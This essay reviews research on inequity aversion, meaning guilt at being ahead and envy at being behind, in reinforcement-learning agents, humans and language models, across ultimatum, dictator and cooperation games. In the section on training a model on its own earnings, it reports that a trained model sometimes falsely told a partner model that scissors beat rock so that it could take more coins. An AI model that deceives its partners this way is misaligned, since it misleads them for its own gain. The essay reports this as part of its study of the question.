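Even a population whose accepters always demand half can't keep out a pair made up of a greedy offerer and an accepter that gives way. The likely reason is that as long as every offer is fair, accepters that insist on half and accepters that give way earn the same, so selection doesn't remove the second kind. Once enough of them are present, greedy offerers earn more than fair ones. Q-learning agents show a similar weakness. A responder that gets fair offers loses nothing at first by lowering its threshold, but the proposer can then offer less.

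### Selfish proposers and fair-minded ones

Fair offers in these experiments came from agents whose only reward was their own payoff. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, added an explicit preference for equality and kept roles fixed. Each agent had one table for its own payoff and another for a fairness reward, which both agents received whenever their payoffs were equal. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much the fairness table counted.

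Without the fairness reward, about 85% of choices were already fair. As its weight increased, proposers moved towards always offering half. Responders mostly accepted low offers when the fairness reward was 0.2 and its weight was 0.5, though they rarely received any. At a weight of 0.8, they again mostly demanded half. When only fairness counted, they had no preference between thresholds, because a refusal leaves both agents with nothing, which is also equal.

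The middle case shows the difference between fair behaviour and a fair preference. A selfish proposer learns to offer less when a responder is willing to accept less, but proposers whose fair preference had a weight of 0.5 kept offering half. Below a weight of about 0.3, proposers were still likely to take advantage of a low threshold.

In another version, the proposer was purely selfish and could see only its own last offer, while the responder kept both objectives. If the responder cared little about fairness, both agents settled on the low offer. With a selfish responder, this version differed from the one with 85% fair choices only in that the proposer couldn't see the responder's last threshold. Removing this information eliminated fairness, perhaps because the proposer could no longer learn to raise its offer in response to a demand.

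The selfish proposer offered half if the responder cared enough about fairness. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a responder in a single round refuses an offer of 0.3 if its α is above 0.75, because accepting would leave it 0.4 behind. The weaker agent's aversion to being behind can therefore make the stronger agent behave fairly, even if the stronger agent has no aversion to being ahead.

### One policy in both roles

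In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so the same policy plays both sides. Whether this leads it to treat the weaker side well depends on how training assigns credit.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models this way on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One set of weights played both roles, and the prompt told the model which role it had, so that it could learn a different strategy for each. After a game, the update for each response used the return of the role that had produced it, minus the average return for that role:

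advantage = return of this role − average return of this role

Subtracting a separate average for each role means that a favourable position doesn't count as good play. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses the same correction. When Liu and colleagues trained models without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps.

Apply this update to a single round of the sharing model. When the policy shares in the strong role, that role's return falls by s, so the update makes sharing less likely. The gift of b·s goes to the weak role, which took no action that the update could reinforce. The policy therefore learns to keep everything, even though its partner has the same weights. If training gave each action credit for both roles' returns, sharing would count as (b − 1)s and the policy would learn to share. (This is an inference from the update rule. The games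 in *SPIRAL* are zero-sum, so no gift in them could raise the total.)

Keeping a separate average for each role doesn't discourage being ahead either. If the strong role usually earns 10 and the weak role usually earns 0, an agent that earns 9 in the strong role has scored below that role's average, so it learns to keep its usual lead.

Selection on whole policies works differently. If a program pairs each policy only with its own copies and ranks policies by their average earnings in both roles, r equals 1, and sharing spreads whenever b is above 1. Self-play alone doesn't guarantee sharing, because the same shared weights can produce opposite results under the two methods.

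Shared weights might still carry a habit from one role to the other, at least early in training. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared one shared policy with two separate ones for language models that worked together, one searching and the other generating answers. The shared policy did slightly better at first, but the separate policies overtook it as the roles became more specialised. The task did not involve sharing points, but the result suggests that what a policy learns in one role may affect the other less as training continues.

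A designer could prevent such specialisation by making all the agents follow the same policy. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021), this kept a group of pursuers from taking on different roles. Their rewards became more equal, but when the pursuers were slow and needed to divide up the work, they caught their target less often, and their rewards were then equal partly because they all failed.

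### Testing for an aversion to being ahead

A policy that can observe its role, its partner or the number of rounds left can learn to share only where sharing pays. Fair behaviour under rotation is therefore weak evidence of an aversion to being ahead. The sharing model suggests better evidence. With b = 3, an agent that is ahead has a reason to share if its cumulative weight on being ahead is above the 0.25 calculated earlier. An agent that shares in the hope of a return responds to different changes:

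| Change to the game | Agent that expects a return | Agent averse to being ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Roles become permanent and the partner can't respond | Stops sharing | Keeps sharing |
| The partner will share whatever the agent does | Stops sharing | Keeps sharing while ahead |
| The agent has the strong role but is far behind in points | Keeps sharing | Stops sharing |

The last change helps identify agents that share purely out of habit. Such an agent would also pass the first two for a while, but it would keep sharing when it was behind.

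A direct experiment would train agents with rotating roles until they share reliably, then fix the roles and continue training. No published experiment appears to have done this. When fixing the roles, the experimenter would also have to remove the partner's power to refuse or retaliate, because the Q-learning agents stayed fair in fixed roles when responders could refuse. One group would learn only from the game's reward, and another from the same reward with a fixed penalty for being ahead. A third group would keep rotating roles, to show how much sharing changes with further training alone.

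The researchers should measure sharing as soon as they fix the roles, before any more training. If sharing stops at once, the policy had already learned to share only when roles rotate. If it continues and then fades in the group without the penalty, those agents had a habit of sharing that their earnings no longer reinforced. A strong habit fades slowly, so the experiment would have to run long enough to distinguish it from a lasting motive.

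If the group with the fixed penalty kept sharing, that wouldn't show that the aversion itself lasts. A test of that would also have to let selection change the weights, as in the experiment proposed in the last section.

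## Aversion to being ahead learned from others or from text

In the grid-world experiments, an agent was averse to being ahead because a designer gave it a penalty for being ahead. People learn some of their ideas of fairness from each other, and a language model may pick up these ideas by learning to predict human writing. In both cases, nobody fixes β, the strength of the aversion, so later experience or training could also reduce it.

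### When people mind being ahead

Children seem to dislike being behind several years before they dislike being ahead. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) say the first aversion appears at about age four and the second at about eight. They cite work including a 2015 study by Blake and colleagues of children in seven societies, and add that aversion to being ahead is uncommon even in adults.

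Much of this evidence comes from whether people refuse unequal offers, which is a demanding test of guilt. In an ultimatum game over 100 cents, the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that the receiver refuses under these conditions:

| Offer to the receiver | Receiver refuses if |
|---|---|
| 10 cents | α is above 0.125 |
| 30 cents | α is above 0.75 |
| 70 cents | β is above 1.75 |
| 90 cents | β is above 1.125 |

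Fehr and Schmidt require β to be below 1, so nobody in their model would refuse the last two offers. Someone with β = 0.6 would give away half of a dollar but would still accept an offer of 90 cents. The late appearance of guilt may therefore partly reflect how much it costs to refuse an advantage.

Depending on the choices used, estimates of aversion to being ahead can be higher than estimates of aversion to being behind. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), the average guilt weight (β, aversion to being ahead) was 0.256, the average envy weight (α, aversion to being behind) was 0.015, and 68% of the people making choices had a higher β than α. The weights varied widely between people.

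### Teaching people to refuse an advantage

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can learn to mind being ahead. Participants first accepted or refused offers of about 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar for themselves. They then answered 100 offers on behalf of another receiver, the teacher, with none of their own earnings at stake. After each answer, they found out what the teacher would have preferred. Finally, they accepted or refused offers for themselves again.

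In the first experiment, 100 participants had a teacher who usually refused low offers but accepted generous ones. Another 100 had a teacher who usually refused both. Relative to the first group, the second group's refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points for 70-cent offers and 15 points for 90-cent offers, and its fairness ratings for these offers fell by about one point on a seven-point scale.

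Zhang and colleagues compared two main explanations of how participants learned the teacher's answers. In simple reinforcement learning, a participant learns separately how well accepting and refusing work for each type of offer. In the other explanation, the participant infers the teacher's α and β. If the teacher refuses 70 cents, β must be above 1.75 by the formula, and the participant's estimate moves towards that value. At β = 1.75, an offer of 90 cents is worth 90 − 1.75 × 80 = −50 to the teacher, so the participant expects the teacher to refuse it even without having seen the teacher refuse such an offer.

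The inference model fitted best of the seven models tested, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also fitted better than a reinforcement-learning model that applied each lesson to similar offers. But a model with fixed values of α and β, which did not learn, fitted better than the three simplest reinforcement-learning models. Part of the inference model's advantage may therefore come from describing people's preferences well rather than how they learn.

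The second experiment tested the prediction about unseen offers. Participants got no feedback on offers of 10 or 90 cents. In the final phase, the change in refusals of 90-cent offers was still 12 points higher in the group whose teacher disliked both kinds of inequality. The analysis included 97 people in each group.

The study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't establish that people learned guilt, because it had no group without a teacher. In the published peer review, one reviewer notes that the difference in the second experiment arose because refusals fell among people whose teacher accepted generous offers. Refusals in the other group did not change significantly. Participants may therefore have learned to accept being ahead. The journal eLife rates the evidence for the main claims "incomplete".

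If the reviewer is right, people who feel guilty about being ahead might stop feeling that way when those around them accept their own advantages. The experiment can't show how long either change lasts, since it measured participants' own choices only once after the lessons.

### Estimating guilt and envy in language models

Researchers can't read β directly from a language model, so they have to estimate it from the model's choices. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated both weights for Gemma-7B, a small Google model. The model played both roles in an ultimatum game with 2 to 10 points to divide, 100 times at each setting.

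They report α ≈ 0.454 and β ≈ 0.542. This reverses the usual order in humans, whose typical values they give as 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer and, in the versions that gave the players a gender, offered 46% to 48% on average.

Neither estimate is secure. A responder with α = 0.454 would refuse an offer of 1 point out of 10, because accepting would be worth 1 − 0.454 × 8 ≈ −2.6. Only a responder with an α of at most 0.125 would accept that offer, so a single value of 0.454 doesn't fit the behaviour described.

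The estimate of β has a different problem, because it comes from the offers. A selfish proposer that expects the other player to reject a low offer would also offer about half, as the Q-learning agents did in the last section. A dictator game avoids this problem because the other player can't refuse. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites a study by Cook and colleagues that estimates inequity aversion from choices of this kind.

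Even a good estimate from one test may not predict a model's play in other games. Abels and colleagues used instructions to give models 24 different sets of priorities, then compared their choices in 15 standard tests of preferences with their play in a public-goods game, a commons game and a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but behavioural models fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others. The utility function they used gives inequality the same weight whichever player is ahead, so it can't show whether aversion to being ahead or aversion to being behind carries over better.

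### When a model's reasoning mentions fairness

A model's written reasoning can suggest a concern for equality that its choices don't establish. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied Google's Gemini Pro in a game about sharing network capacity and a game in which each player chose how much to produce and the price fell as total output rose. They found that the model's reasoning often referred to fairness.

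They describe the agents' choices with the payoff

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θ · Σ πⱼ − (γ/2) · Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

Here π is a player's profit and x is its action, such as how much it produces. The agent estimates the other players' profits, and the weight θ measures concern for those profits. Yao and colleagues call γ inequity aversion, but it applies to differences in actions, not profits. Because the difference is squared, the penalty is also the same whether a player produces more or less than the other. The method therefore doesn't separate aversion to being ahead from aversion to being behind.

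Yao and colleagues' main example of a positive γ is closer to envy. After the experimenters made the opponent raise its output to 5.625, the agent produced 5, although 4.69 would have earned it the most. It was behind, earning 21.9 to the opponent's 24.6. Yao and colleagues obtained γ = 1 by setting θ to zero, but one choice can't determine both weights. Setting γ to zero and θ to −0.11 fits equally well, and would mean that the agent wanted to reduce its opponent's profit.

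The agents also stopped matching each other's actions when one valued the product much more than the other. In the last round, an agent played purely for its own profit. Both results are consistent with agents that treat equality as a way to keep cooperation going, and drop it when it would lose them too much profit or when no later rounds remain. The instructions may have encouraged this, since those in the network game included signalling cooperation with a low bid, matching a low bid from the opponent and punishing exploitation.

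### Reasoning models and post-training

Models trained to reason at length before answering often share less than others. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16% of prisoner's dilemmas and 20% of public-goods games, significantly less often than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. It also gave less in the dictator game. That result is better evidence about guilt than the other two because fear of refusal can't explain giving in the dictator game, although altruism still can.

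*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar difference in public-goods games where players could join an institution that punished free riders. Reasoning models free-rode much more often than non-reasoning models, which almost never did.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), more recent reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. A guilty agent would treat the two kinds of partner differently, but so might a selfish agent that expected to gain from cooperation over several rounds.

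In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) followed seven families of small open models through successive stages of training, because comparing a reasoning model with a different non-reasoning model doesn't isolate the effect of training. The base version was trained only to predict text, the second was also trained on example answers, and the third was trained further on preferences or rewards. None of this training was aimed at the games used in the test.

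Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see up to 40 past rounds, averaged over the four payoff settings reported for each game.

| Game | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Commons | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Paying to help others | 54% | 14% | 10% |

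Most of the fall happened when the models were trained on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. It may not be a loss of fairness, because the base models may have been choosing between the two options partly at random. In these three games they cooperated slightly more than half the time and hardly responded to the payoffs.

The trained models cooperated less when they were shown a longer record of past rounds. Across six games, showing 40 rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by 8 percentage points after training on example answers, by 11 points after the later stage, and by about 1 point in the base models. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that stops cooperating after a defection gives its partner a reason to stop too, and neither readily starts again.

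A model's choices in one-shot games can give the wrong impression of how it behaves in repeated play. Models from the last training stage contributed 9 percentage points more often than models trained only on example answers in one-shot public-goods games, but about 1 percentage point less often in repeated play.

Liu and colleagues also told models either that the current round was the final one or that another would probably follow. Models from the last stage showed 25 points less restraint in the commons game when they expected no further rounds, so their restraint depended partly on the prospect of future rounds. Their contributions in the public-goods game did not depend on that prospect. Their contribution rate was 4 points higher in the final round, even though keeping the contribution always earned more there. This could reflect concern for others, but it could also reflect habit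 or a failure to work out the payoffs.

### Training a model on its own earnings

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to maximize their own earnings in three two-player games. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model earned more than the greedy payoff at the start of training but not by the end. So the models lost some cooperation they had learned in earlier training when they were trained only on their own earnings.

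This kind of training has no penalty to preserve the habit of sharing. But another of the games shows that agents can stop cooperating without losing their guilt. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. A private rock-paper-scissors hand makes each coin worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each claims some of the coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each.

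| Division | Player with the winning hand | Other player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim everything | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| The other player claims nothing | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Equal earnings | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Training on individual earnings produced the first division, with an average of 27.5 points per round. Training on the players' combined earnings produced almost exactly the second, with 49.9. The difference arises mainly because the weaker player, when trained on its own earnings, does not give up 5 points so that the stronger one gains 50. Guilt about being ahead in a single round would not motivate this sacrifice, since the weaker player is behind. Such guilt would hardly affect the stronger player either, because under the Fehr-Schmidt formula that player gives up a coin only if β is above 0.91.

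Guilt about the running total would matter more. Piche and colleagues paired the selfishly trained models with models trained on combined earnings, and the selfish ones earned 50.6 points per round to their partners' 17.5. They were soon far ahead overall. In the rounds where they had the losing hand, they could have given up 5 points to provide their partner with 50 more. With a running total in their favour, that is worthwhile at any β above 0.09. They kept claiming coins, so if they compared total earnings at all, their guilt was very weak. (This is a calculation from the payoffs. Piche and colleagues did not estimate α or β before or after training.)

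Training can change what a model says as well as how much it takes. Models trained against each other usually reported their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins. But a model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model, sometimes said that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS accepted this and took fewer coins.

Models trained on individual rewards still cooperated when their partners could retaliate. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how other learners respond, to train models that cooperated with each other and punished greed, although two of eight runs still became greedy. A new model trained only on its own earnings against these fixed partners learned to cooperate. Such cooperation needn't involve guilt. In the Trust-and-Split game, the Advantage Alignment models earned 44.9 points against partners trained on combined earnings,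 which earned 37.1.

The players in Trust-and-Split had the winning hand equally often on average, so none had a lasting advantage. No published study appears to track β during training in a language model that is always ahead. Such a study could always give the model the winning hand and test it with separate dictator games at intervals during training. Varying how much the model gave up with each gift and how much its partner gained would help distinguish a falling β from a change in strategy.
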